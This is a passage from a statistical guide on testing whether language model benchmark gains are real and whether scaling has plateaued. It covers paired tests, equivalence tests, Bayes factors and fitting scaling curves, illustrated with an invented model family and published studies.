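The number of repeated attempts needed rises quickly as the gain to be detected shrinks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement in an AI agent with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. These estimates cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks, so a claim about other tasks would also have to allow for ω².

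With enough attempts at each question, even a trivial gain can become statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, where one model has a 60% chance of answering each one correctly and the other has a 61% chance. The gap is the same on every question, so ω² is zero and enough attempts will show that the gap is real. Whether a one-point gain is worth having depends on the smallest gain that matters.

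### Testing a published claim

In *Scaling over Scaling*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report a gap exactly as large as the one in the invented family. They studied what happens when a model spends more computation on each problem, using two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. On MATH-500, they report that the version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.6% and the version with 7 billion scored 82.0%. They conclude that extra computation on each problem can be an efficient alternative to a larger model.

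The 1.6-point gap is eight problems out of 500, 418 against 410. The unpaired standard error is √(0.836 × 0.164/500 + 0.820 × 0.180/500) = 2.4 points, so the gap is about two thirds of a standard error and the p-value is about 0.5. Wang's approximation for paired data gives a standard error of about 1.7 points and a p-value of about 0.35. The paper doesn't report how many problems the two models differed on, but with a lead of eight, the gap is significant (McNemar's χ² above 3.84) only if they differed on 16 or fewer. The medium and large models of the invented family differ on 68, and Wang's approximation implies about 70 for these two.

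The comparison also mixes two protocols. The smaller model's 83.6% is a majority vote over 32 answers to each problem, while the larger model's 82.0% comes from single answers. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same number of answers, the larger one was ahead every time:

| Answers per problem | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.2% | 82.0% | 7.8 points |
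| 4 (majority vote) | 79.2% | 85.8% | 6.6 |
| 8 (majority vote) | 81.6% | 85.4% | 3.8 |
| 32 (majority vote) | 83.6% | 86.8% | 3.2 |

The gap narrows as each vote includes more answers. At 32 answers, it is about 1.4 unpaired standard errors, or about two by the paired approximation, so the evidence that the larger model still leads is borderline.

The single-answer scores look low as well. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, edbeeching's *Reproducing Deepseek's numbers for MATH-500* reports 81.6% for the smaller model and 91.8% for the larger, close to DeepSeek's own 83.9% and 92.8%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports averages over three runs of 84.9% and 94.1%, with standard deviations of 0.3 points. All three sources put the larger model's single answers about ten points above the 82.0% in the disputed comparison. The problems are the same, so data noise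 can't explain the difference, and ten points is far too much for prediction noise. Something in how the researchers ran the test must have lowered the scores.

The claim that the smaller model overtook the larger one therefore has little support. The smaller model's 32-answer vote would trail the other groups' single-answer scores for the larger model by eight to ten points. That comparison is slightly unfair to the smaller model, because a vote starting from a single-answer score of 84.9% would probably finish above 83.6%. None of the three sources reports a vote, so they don't show how close it would come to the larger model's scores.

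### Many sizes and many benchmarks

Comparing more models on more benchmarks produces more false alarms. Suppose the developer of the invented family runs it on ten benchmarks and compares small with medium and medium with large on each, making 20 significance tests. If size made no difference, each test would still have a 5% chance of a significant result. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant in 64% of such studies.

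The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25%. It limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it reduces power. On a 500-question benchmark, the minimum detectable difference between the medium and large models rises from 4.6 to 6.4 points. Holm's method keeps the same 5% limit and loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

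Even on one benchmark, comparing every pair in the invented family takes three tests, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 1.67%. The difference between small and medium, with a p-value of 0.025, is no longer significant. The difference between small and large still is, because the large model wins 58 questions and loses 30, which gives a p-value of 0.003. The data then support the claim that the largest model is better than the smallest, but they don't show which step brought the improvement.

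For each of the 40 comparisons described above, which covered five models on four benchmarks, Kotawala checked whether the benchmark had enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Before correction, 11 comparisons failed this check, including all seven with gaps of two points or less but none with gaps above five points. Correcting for 40 tests roughly doubled the number of questions required and raised the number of failures to 14.

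These methods protect against reporting false gains, but they also make real gains easier to miss. This favours anyone who argues for a plateau because no gain was significant. Researchers should decide which comparisons to run and which correction to apply before seeing the results.

Pooling the benchmarks works in the other direction and adds power. Wang recommends converting each paired difference into a z-score, the difference divided by its standard error, and combining them:

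pooled z = Σ wᵢzᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

The weights wᵢ set how much each benchmark counts, and Wang suggests equal weights as a starting point. The step from medium to large has a z-score of 0.97. If the large model showed the same gain on five separate benchmarks of 500 questions each, the pooled z-score would be 0.97 × √5 = 2.17 (p = 0.03), which is significant even though none of the five results would be significant alone. Averaging the raw scores instead can be worse than using a single benchmark. Wang's example is MMLU, with roughly 10,000 questions, and HumanEval, with roughly 100. If their raw scores count equally in the average, the noise in HumanEval swamps the more precise MMLU result.

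A pooled result can hide disagreement between benchmarks. A larger model might gain three points on knowledge questions and nothing on arithmetic, so Wang advises checking that the individual z-scores are consistent before pooling them. Pooling also can't remove noise that the benchmarks share. An unlucky training run could lower the large model's scores on all five benchmarks, and adding a sixth would not reveal the problem.

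## Why is a non-significant gain not evidence of a plateau?

The largest model in the invented family scored 1.6 points above the medium one, but the gain was not significant in the paired test. A significance test can only give evidence against the hypothesis that the true gain is zero, so this result doesn't show that the extra size brought nothing. The true gain could be zero or any other value that fits the data.

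### What a non-significant result leaves open

The paired 95% interval for this step runs from −1.6 to +4.8 points. It contains zero, but it also contains 4.0, the gain from the small model to the medium one, so the second tenfold increase in size may have helped as much as the first. The measured gain of 1.6 points is halfway between 0 and 3.2, so the data fit a true gain of 3.2 points as well as they fit no gain.

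How strongly a non-significant result counts against a gain depends on the power of the test. On these 500 questions, a test would be non-significant 95% of the time if the true gain were zero and 77% of the time if it were two points. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise the probability of no gain from 50% to about 55% after a non-significant result. With 10,700 questions, a true two-point gain would almost always be significant, so a non-significant result would be strong evidence against a gain that large.

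Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, distinguish evidence of no meaningful difference from no evidence of a difference. Researchers often confuse the two. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as evidence that the effect did not exist.

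### A definition of a plateau that relies on non-significance

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) build this inference into a formal definition. They study AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools, on a benchmark called General AgentBench. They vary the context budget, not model size. The budget is the amount of text, including tool results, that an agent accumulates before it has to answer. If an agent tries to stop early, the researchers prompt it to continue. Their statistical rule would work the same way on a series of model sizes.

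The agent attempts the same tasks at each budget, starting afresh every time. For the step from one budget to the next, the researchers take each task's change in score and calculate a lower confidence bound for the average change:

C = d̄ − 1.645 × σ̂ × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here d̄ is the average change and σ̂ is its standard error, which they estimate by resampling the tasks 10,000 times. The square root corrects for drawing n tasks from a fixed pool of N. A step counts as a gain if C is above zero, and the plateau starts where the last such step ends. If no step counts as a gain, they conclude that the model does not benefit from a larger budget.

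Their worked example tests Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on 189 of 1,909 search tasks, with budgets of 64,000, 80,000, 96,000, 112,000 and 128,000 tokens. C was above zero for the first three steps and −0.045 for the last, so they placed the plateau at 112,000 tokens.

A lower bound of −0.045 means the data are compatible with a loss of 4.5 points. To show that the agent had stopped improving, the researchers would need an upper bound, which depends on how many tasks had different results in the two runs. If the results differed on 10% of tasks, a lower bound of −4.5 points would correspond to a measured change of −0.9 points and an upper bound of +2.7. If they differed on 20%, the measured change would be +0.6 and the upper bound +5.7, so the agent could have gained more than five points in the step that supposedly marks the plateau. Changing the minus sign in the formula to a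 plus gives the upper bound from the same bootstrap.

The rule also makes the plateau depend on the design of the study. Li and colleagues write that closer spacing between budgets locates the plateau more precisely. But closer spacing makes each step's true gain smaller, while the noise in each comparison stays about the same because the agent starts over at every budget. Suppose an agent's true accuracy rises steadily by 24 points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and its results at neighbouring budgets differ on 20% of tasks. The table gives the probability that the last step does not count as a gain, which would lead a researcher following the rule to report a plateau that does not exist.

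| Tasks | Steps | True gain per step | Chance of a false plateau | With Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | 4 | 6.0 points | 38% | 62% |
| 189 | 8 | 3.0 | 75% | 94% |
| 189 | 16 | 1.5 | 88% | 99% |
| 95 | 4 | 6.0 | 62% | 82% |
| 400 | 4 | 6.0 | 8% | 22% |

Testing on fewer tasks likewise makes the "plateau" appear earlier. General AgentBench has 189 search tasks but only 75 reasoning tasks, so a gain that would be significant in search could easily be non-significant in reasoning. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for the number of steps, as Li and colleagues do in their appendix. Here the correction makes a false plateau more likely.

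The correction for the fixed pool of tasks has a smaller flaw. If the researchers ran all 1,909 tasks once at each budget, the formula would give an uncertainty of zero, although a second run would produce different scores. The correction should shrink data noise but not prediction noise. With 189 tasks, the flaw narrows the bound by at most 5%.

The study has evidence for a plateau beyond the rule. The researchers plotted accuracy against budget for five models in four domains. The curves generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though some fell from the start. A falling curve is better evidence than the lack of a significant gain, because the best estimate of the gain is then negative. For two models in coding and tool use, the researchers also prolonged the runs in three ways: with a plain prompt to continue, by having the agent summarise its progress before each turn, and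 with feedback from a stronger model, GPT-5. GPT-5's feedback raised the scores, especially in coding, but the curves flattened or fell with all three methods. It therefore seems unlikely that one poor way of prolonging the runs caused the pattern. The study leaves uncertain where each plateau begins and how large a gain could still lie beyond it.

### Ruling out a gain that matters

A test that can support a plateau starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the larger model is better by at least the smallest gain that matters (the margin), and tries to reject it. For a test at the 5% level, the calculation is

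upper bound = measured gain + 1.645 × standard error

and the data support a plateau if the upper bound lies below the margin. This is a test of non-superiority. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes its mirror image, the non-inferiority test, for showing that a cheaper or simpler model is not meaningfully worse than the one it would replace. Showing that the medium model is non-inferior to the large one within two points is the same calculation as showing that the large model gains less than two.

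For the step from medium to large, the upper bound on the gain is 1.6 + 1.645 × 1.65 = 4.3 points. This exceeds the two-point margin, so the data do not support a plateau. It also exceeds 4.0 points, the apparent gain from the first tenfold increase, so the developer cannot even say that the second increase helped less than that.

Even a measured gain of exactly zero would not have shown a plateau. If the two models had the same score but still differed on 13.6% of the questions, the upper bound on the gain would be 2.7 points. Models with the same score usually do differ on some questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with compressed versions of themselves, which store the parameters less precisely so that they take less compute to run. The two had the same accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, and in 128 of those 145 they got different questions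 right.

Researchers can test the same data for both any gain and a gain that matters. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, describes the four possible combinations of results. The table applies them to the step from medium to large, with a two-point margin and the same rate of disagreement between the models. The rows with 10,000 questions are hypothetical.

| Questions | Measured gain | Upper bound | Significant gain? | Gain below two points? | Conclusion |
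|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 points | 4.3 points | no | no | undecided |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | no | yes | plateau |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 | yes | yes | plateau, with a real but unimportant gain |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 3.6 | yes | no | no plateau |

Of Singh's 1,707 comparisons between an original model and its compressed version, 1,317 showed no significant difference. In 1,207 of those 1,317 (92%), the data also could not establish that the two scores were within two points of each other. Many of the comparisons cover few questions, so this share would be lower on large benchmarks.

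### How many questions a plateau claim needs

The sample-size formula resembles the one for detecting a gain, but the distance that matters is the one between the margin and the true gain:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × variance of d / (margin − true gain)²

The next table gives the number of questions needed to support a plateau 80% of the time, for two models that disagree as often as the medium and large models do.

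| Margin | True gain 0 | True gain 0.5 points | True gain 1 point | True gain 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,400 | 33,600 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 points | 2,100 | 3,700 | 8,400 | 52,600 |
| 3 points | 930 | 1,350 | 2,100 | 4,300 |
| 4 points | 530 | 690 | 930 | 1,460 |

Even if size had stopped helping completely, the developer would need about four times as many questions to show that the gain is less than two points, and about 17 times as many to show that it is less than one point. If the true gain were 1.6 points, the developer would need more than 50,000 questions to show that it is less than two.

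Singh calculated similar requirements from how often original and compressed models disagreed, assuming no true difference between them. At a two-point margin, the typical requirement was 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. GPQA is harder but needed fewer questions because compression changed only 4.8% of the models' results on it, against 14.0% on MMLU. As in detecting a gain, the requirement depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. Two sizes of model probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so these figures are likely to be too low for a study of scaling.

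### Showing that two models perform the same

Showing that two models perform equally well, for example that compression does no harm, requires ruling out a loss as well as a gain. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The researcher sets a margin on both sides of zero, and the data must reject both a gain and a loss at least as large as the margin. This is equivalent to requiring that the whole 90% confidence interval lie between the two margins. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. The method comes from drug research. As Tomek and colleagues explain, regulators accept a generic drug if the 90% interval for the ratio of its measured exposure to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

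The 90% interval for the gain from the medium to the large model runs from −1.1 to +4.3 points. With a two-point margin, the data rule out a loss of two points but not a gain of two points. A plateau claim only requires ruling out the gain, because a larger model that scores worse has not gained either. Lakens also allows researchers to test only one bound when they care about only one direction.

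Passing both tests takes more data. If the true difference is zero, the 0.84 in the formula becomes 1.28, and the developer would need about 2,900 questions for a two-point margin or 11,600 for a one-point margin. Singh uses 0.84 for the two-sided test, which gives enough questions for a one-sided test, but the two-sided test would succeed only about 60% of the time.

Equivalence tests are becoming more common in the evaluation of language models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used two one-sided tests (TOST) to compare all 28 pairs of eight models whose scores clustered near the top of its scale. It set a margin of five points and repeated the analysis at three and seven. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of three points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, about a fifth of a standard deviation of the scores.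 It matched scores by text segment and also reported results for wider margins.

A test can follow this procedure and still rest on weak data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds two experimental conditions equivalent within 5%, based on three runs of each. Those runs differ only because the servers do not return identical answers every time, so the test does not account for data noise. The researchers could not run a paired test because they had not linked the results for individual questions across the conditions. They acknowledge both problems.

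Published claims of equivalence often involve no such test. Singh examined 16 claims, from papers, model descriptions and company documents, that compression had left a model's performance essentially unchanged. None stated in advance what margin of loss would count as no change, and none released question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim, so readers could not verify the claims. Of the 11 claims that reported enough detail to check, ten used enough questions for a two-point margin by Singh's formula, so the benchmarks were not obviously too small.

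### Choosing the margin

A researcher who wants to find a plateau can do so by choosing a wide margin. With a margin of ten points, all three models in the invented family are equivalent. The large model beats the small one by 5.6 points, with an upper bound of 8.7, so the scores would count as a plateau despite a hundredfold increase in size. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses a ten-point margin to compare models' scores in the two languages. It classed four models' scores as equivalent even though they differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points. The benchmark's creators chose ten points to match the width of their difficulty bands, but a gap of 4.8 points would matter to many users.

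A small change in the margin can change which results count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares five ways of deciding which part of a model processes each token. With a margin of 0.02 in loss, five of the ten pairs of methods were equivalent. With 0.03, all ten were. The study also included a different method as a control, to check that its measurements could detect a difference. The control's loss differed from the best of the five by 0.033, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. That difference exceeds a margin of 0.03, but the whole interval lies within 0.05, the widest margin reported, so at that margin even the control would count as equivalent. A scaling study could include a similar control, a pair of model sizes between which the benchmark should show a gain.

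When there is no obvious smallest gain that matters, Lakens suggests setting the margin to the smallest difference that the study has enough power to rule out. For 500 questions and a two-sided test, that is 4.8 points. The interval from −1.1 to +4.3 lies within this margin, so the developer could declare the large and medium models equivalent. Under this approach, a smaller benchmark has a wider margin, which makes it a poor choice for claims about plateaus. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a two-point margin because its authors judged this the smallest difference that 2,000 questions could resolve. They registered the margin in advance and point out that someone for whom mistakes have serious consequences should use a smaller one.

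It is better to choose the margin based on a decision. A developer could ask how many points would justify the cost of training a model ten times larger, and a forecaster could ask how small a gain would change the forecast. The test should also compare the two ends of the size range, because ten steps that each add 1.5 points all fall within a two-point margin but together add 15 points.

### Bayesian alternatives

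Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution of how likely the researcher thinks each possible gain is before seeing the data. They then use the data to update it. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes two ways to use these methods to argue that an effect is absent.

The Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a gain of exactly zero with how well they fit the alternative, averaged over the gains that the prior allows. Halsey cites a convention in which a factor of 3 in favour of zero is moderate evidence and 10 is strong evidence. The table gives the factor for the step from medium to large, using bell-shaped priors centred on zero.

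| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor in favour of no gain |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.2 |
| 4 points | 1.8 |
| 10 points | 3.9 |
| 30 points | 11.4 |

The data are the same in every row. The wide priors give weight to large gains that the data rule out, so a gain of zero looks better by comparison. A standard deviation of 30 points is unrealistic here, because a model that scores 80% can gain at most 20 points, yet it turns an inconclusive test into "strong" evidence of a plateau. The Bayes factor also tests for a gain of exactly zero, whereas a plateau only requires a gain smaller than the margin.

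The other method is closer to the definition of a plateau. The researcher calculates the posterior distribution of the gain and checks how much of it lies below the two-point margin. If every gain is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the large model's true gain is below the margin is 60%. The probability is 97% for a sceptic who expects a gain near zero, give or take one point, and 33% for someone who expects another four-point gain, give or take two.

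The data slightly lowered the sceptic's probability of a plateau, from 98% to 97%, so the high final figure comes from the sceptic's prior. For the person who expected four points, the data raised the probability from 16% to 33%. A researcher who uses this method should therefore publish the probability both before and after seeing the data, and repeat the calculation with a prior that someone on the other side of the argument would accept.

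## How can flattening be tested across a series of model sizes?

In the invented family, the gain from the small to the medium model was significant and the gain from medium to large was not. Each p-value is for a comparison of one gain with zero, so this pattern doesn't prove that the gains shrank. Testing whether they shrank requires a separate comparison of the two gains with each other.

### Testing the change in gain

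Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, warn that a change in statistical significance is often not significant. Gelman's blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* gives an example in which two experiments estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so chance could easily explain it.

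The mistake also occurs with p-values far from the 5% threshold. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers call very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which they usually ignore. The two results are only 1.5 standard errors apart.

For three sizes of model tested on the same questions, we can calculate the change in gain question by question. It is the large model's score minus the medium model's, less the medium model's score minus the small model's:

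change in gain = large − 2 × medium + small

| Change in gain | Models that answered correctly | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | small and large only | 18 |
| +1 | only the small or only the large | 32 |
| 0 | all three or none | 382 |
| −1 | medium and one other | 56 |
| −2 | medium only | 12 |

These add up to −12, or −2.4 points on 500 questions, which is the drop in the gain from 4.0 to 1.6 points. The variance is 208/500 − (12/500)² = 0.415, and the standard error is √(0.415/500) = 2.9 points. The 95% interval for the change is −8.0 to +3.2 points, so the second tenfold increase in size may have helped much less than the first, or somewhat more.

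The standard error of the difference between the two gains is larger than that of either gain (1.8 and 1.65 points), partly because the medium model's score counts twice there. If the medium model happens to do well on these questions, the first gain comes out too large and the second too small, which can look just like a plateau.

A change in gain is also harder to detect than a gain. In the invented family, detecting a two-point gain from medium to large with 80% power would take about 2,700 questions, while detecting a two-point fall in the gain from one step to the next would take about 8,100. With 500 questions, the smallest change in gain the test could reliably detect is 8.1 points. After a first gain of 4.0 points, accuracy would therefore have to fall by about four points at the second step.

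### A line through all the sizes

Regression uses all the sizes. The researcher plots each score against the logarithm of model size, so that every tenfold increase covers the same distance, and fits a straight line by least squares. With three equally spaced sizes, the slope is half the gap between the largest and smallest models' scores, here (81.6 − 76.0)/2 = 2.8 points per tenfold increase. The slope's paired standard error is 0.93 points, and its 95% interval is 1.0 to 4.6. The line passes within 0.8 points of all three scores, which is less than half the standard error of any of them. The invented data therefore show that scores rise with size and are compatible with a steady rise.

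The medium model's score has no effect on this slope. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work out how much each size counts when a researcher extends such a line. They derive the result for loss, but the arithmetic is the same for scores. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weight of size j is

weight = 1/K + (x* − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xₖ − x̄)²

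where K is the number of sizes, xⱼ is the logarithm of size j, x̄ is the average of these logarithms and x* is the logarithm of the size to predict. For a fourth model with 10,000 billion parameters, the weights are −0.67 for the small model, 0.33 for the medium one and 1.33 for the large one. A one-point error in the large model's score moves the prediction by 1.33 points, so an unlucky training run does most damage at the ends of the range.

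A wider range of sizes makes the estimate of the slope more precise. If the three models had 10, 20 and 40 billion parameters and disagreed as often as they do now, the standard error of the slope would rise from 0.93 to 3.1 points per tenfold increase in parameters. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports a real example. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend as pretraining loss improved in one group's models, but the trend was visible in another group's models, which covered a wider range of losses.

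With four or more sizes, a researcher can test for flattening by adding the square of log size to the regression. A negative coefficient on that term means the gains shrink. With exactly three sizes equally spaced in log size, this is the same as testing the change in gain.

### Three rival curves

A straight line eventually passes 100%, so it cannot hold at every model size. Two other curves are common. A logistic curve rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off towards a ceiling, which the researcher can fix at 100% or estimate. In a power law approaching a limit, each tenfold increase in model size closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, as in the scaling law for pretraining loss.

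| Curve | Predicted score at 10,000 billion parameters | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 84.8% | none (passes 100%) |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Power law approaching a limit | 82.2% | 82.7% |

The logistic curve, like the line, comes within 0.8 points of every score. The power law passes exactly through all three, but that is no evidence for it, because it has three adjustable parameters and there are only three scores to match. Further scaling could add about one point on this benchmark according to one curve, and more than 18 according to another.

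Adding questions would not show whether scores keep rising beyond the largest model. Suppose the developer tested the three models on an unlimited number of questions and their expected scores were exactly 76.0%, 80.0% and 81.6%. This would rule out a straight line, but a quadratic curve in log size passes exactly through those scores and predicts that a model with 10,000 billion parameters would score 80.8%, lower than the current largest. Only testing a fourth size could show whether the score rises or falls. A fourth size would still do little to separate the line from the logistic curve, because their predictions are half a point apart.

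The number of models also limits how precisely researchers can measure the slope. The interval from 1.0 to 4.6 points accounts for the choice of questions and the variation in the models' answers, but not for variation between training runs. To include that, a researcher can treat each model as a single data point and estimate the noise from how far the points scatter around the line. Fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise, so the 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. For the invented family, it runs from −6.0 to +11.6 points per tenfold increase. The multiplier falls to 4.3 with four sizes and 2.3 with ten.

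Even a series with many sizes may not determine the shape of the curve. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) fits a power law with a limit to the loss of small models trained on eight amounts of text, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. Five criteria for an acceptable fit were set before the results were known, and none of the main fits met them all. In one case the power law explained 96.5% of the variation, but when each data size was left out in turn and predicted from the others, at most two of the eight predictions fell within two standard deviations. A straight line in log data size also did better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters (58.5 against 71.9, where lower is better). The study varied the amount of text, not model size, but the same checks would work for either.

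*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares a logistic curve with a much more flexible one on thousands of models. The two curves predicted the scores of later models almost equally well.

Many researchers don't compare different types of curve before choosing one. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, found that most fit a form of power law, and that the choice may rest on intuition, earlier work or the data available. Benchmark scores often do not follow any simple curve. When Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, they found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18. On the others, accuracy fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, was noisy or showed no trend.

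### Why the limit is hard to estimate

If a power law gives the right shape, its limit would tell a developer how much scaling has left to offer. For three equally spaced sizes, the limit has a simple formula:

limit = largest model's score + (second gain)² / (first gain − second gain)

For the invented family, the estimated limit is 81.6 + 1.6²/2.4 = 82.7%. This estimate is unreliable because its denominator is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The denominator is the change in gain with its sign reversed, which is 2.4 points with a standard error of 2.9. The next table shows how the limit changes if the medium model answers a few questions differently and the other two scores stay the same.

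| Medium model's correct answers | First gain | Second gain | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 | 4.8 points | 0.8 points | 81.8% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 82.7% |
| 398 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 84.1% |
| 396 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 88.8% |
| 395 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 98.5% |
| 394 | 2.8 | 2.8 | none |

If the medium model had answered six fewer of the 500 questions correctly, the two gains would be equal and the data would no longer imply a plateau at 82.7%. The standard error of that model's score is about nine questions. Even if the true gains were exactly 4.0 and 1.6 points, the second measured gain would match or exceed the first in about one test in five, leaving no limit to estimate.

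Estimates from real training runs are unstable too. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the usual loss formula several times to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, each time using a fresh sample of 128 runs. The curves agreed closely near the data, but their limits varied widely. The researchers conclude that such an estimate is unreliable until the loss has begun to level off, so a developer can estimate the limit well only after getting fairly close to it.

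In one of their experiments, the result depended on the assumption about the limit. They compared two ways of arranging the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. When each design was given its own limit, the one that was worse at the tested sizes appeared to overtake the other at larger sizes, but it never did when the two shared a limit.

Curve fitting adds more uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for curves that match a series of training runs almost equally well. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit implied a 74.6-fold difference in the compute needed to reach the same loss far beyond the data. On four published series, curves that fitted at least as well as the one returned by the standard method implied compute requirements that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread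 comes from the method stopping short of the best fit. Each point in these series is a single training run, and the analysis does not allow for variation between runs.

Adding runs does not settle whether the loss flattens if it is unclear which formula to fit. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two formulas to the results. The standard Chinchilla law gave an irreducible loss of 0.22, while the more flexible Farseer law gave zero. Their average errors on the 117 runs were similar, at 1.03% and 0.82% respectively. The researchers then trained three models with more compute than any in the original set, and the Farseer law predicted all three better. At the best ratio of text to parameters, its error was 0.1%, against 3.4% for the Chinchilla law. This is good evidence that the Farseer law predicts well just beyond the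 range of the data, but much weaker evidence that the loss would fall to zero.

### Carrying the uncertainty into a prediction

A prediction from a fitted curve should come with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the fit. For the straight line, the predicted score at 10,000 billion parameters is the average of the three scores, 79.2%, plus twice the slope, because that size is two tenfold steps above the middle one. Any error in the slope therefore doubles in the prediction. Combining this with the error in the average gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval from 80.3% to 89.3%, which contains the predictions of the logistic curve, the power law and the quadratic.

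Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, do this for a curve with a limit. They studied models that learn to match images with captions, and fitted the error rate as

error = A × (C + B)^−α + E

where C is training compute, E is the limit, and B allows for the errors of a model with almost no training. For each fitted number, they calculate how much the prediction would move if that number changed slightly. They combine these sensitivities, written J, with the covariance matrix of the fitted numbers, which records how uncertain each is and how their errors go together:

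variance of the prediction = Jᵀ × covariance matrix × J

The interval extends a few standard errors on either side of the estimate. As with the straight line, the number of standard errors is larger when there are fewer data points.

They tested the method on models trained with more compute than the ones used for the fit. For a standard design, CLIP, they predicted an accuracy of 79.6% on the image benchmark ImageNet, with an interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. Another group had measured 79.2%. For a newer design, MaMMUT, they predicted 82.0%, with an interval from 81.5% to 82.6%, and then trained the model themselves. It reached 80.3%, well below the interval. They attribute the shortfall to the model seeing the same 1.4 billion image-caption pairs about nine times, when the prediction assumed fresh data. The calculation assumes that the curve and the training conditions stay the same, so the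 true result can fall outside the interval if either changes.

### Small models that nobody tuned properly

Before training a model, developers choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Small models are much more sensitive to these choices than large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with random settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. From these shares we can calculate the chance that at least one of several random settings comes that close.

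| Settings tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 28% |
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99% |
| 64 | 99% | nearly 100% |

A researcher who tries four settings at every size will probably get close to the best possible result for the large model but not for the small one.

Trying too few hyperparameter settings at each model size distorts the curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw no scaling law with 4 settings per size. With 16 the law had not fully appeared, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of larger models. Learning-rate decay, which lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, greatly improved the predictions, but a recognisable law appeared even without it.

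Poor tuning at the small end can also create a false plateau. Suppose it lowered the small model's score in the invented family by 2.4 points. With proper tuning, that model would have scored 78.4%, and each tenfold increase would have added 1.6 points, so the apparent slowdown would be due entirely to poor tuning. A statistical test on the benchmark questions could not reveal this, because the small model's score really is low and the test can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of size.

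### Sizes from different makers and dates

Many charts of score against size combine models from several developers, released over several years, so the models differ in training text, design and post-training as well as size. Suppose that a tenfold increase in size adds three points and a year of better recipes also adds three. A 100-billion-parameter model from 2026 would tie with a 1,000-billion-parameter model from 2025, and the chart would show a plateau. If the larger model were the newer one, the chart would show a gain of six points, twice the true effect of size.

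A regression can include the release date as well as size. The leaderboard estimates in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* come from a regression of this kind, in which q is the score that only 2% of models of a given size and date exceed:

logit(q) = α + β × log size + φ(date) + δ × late + θ × log size × late

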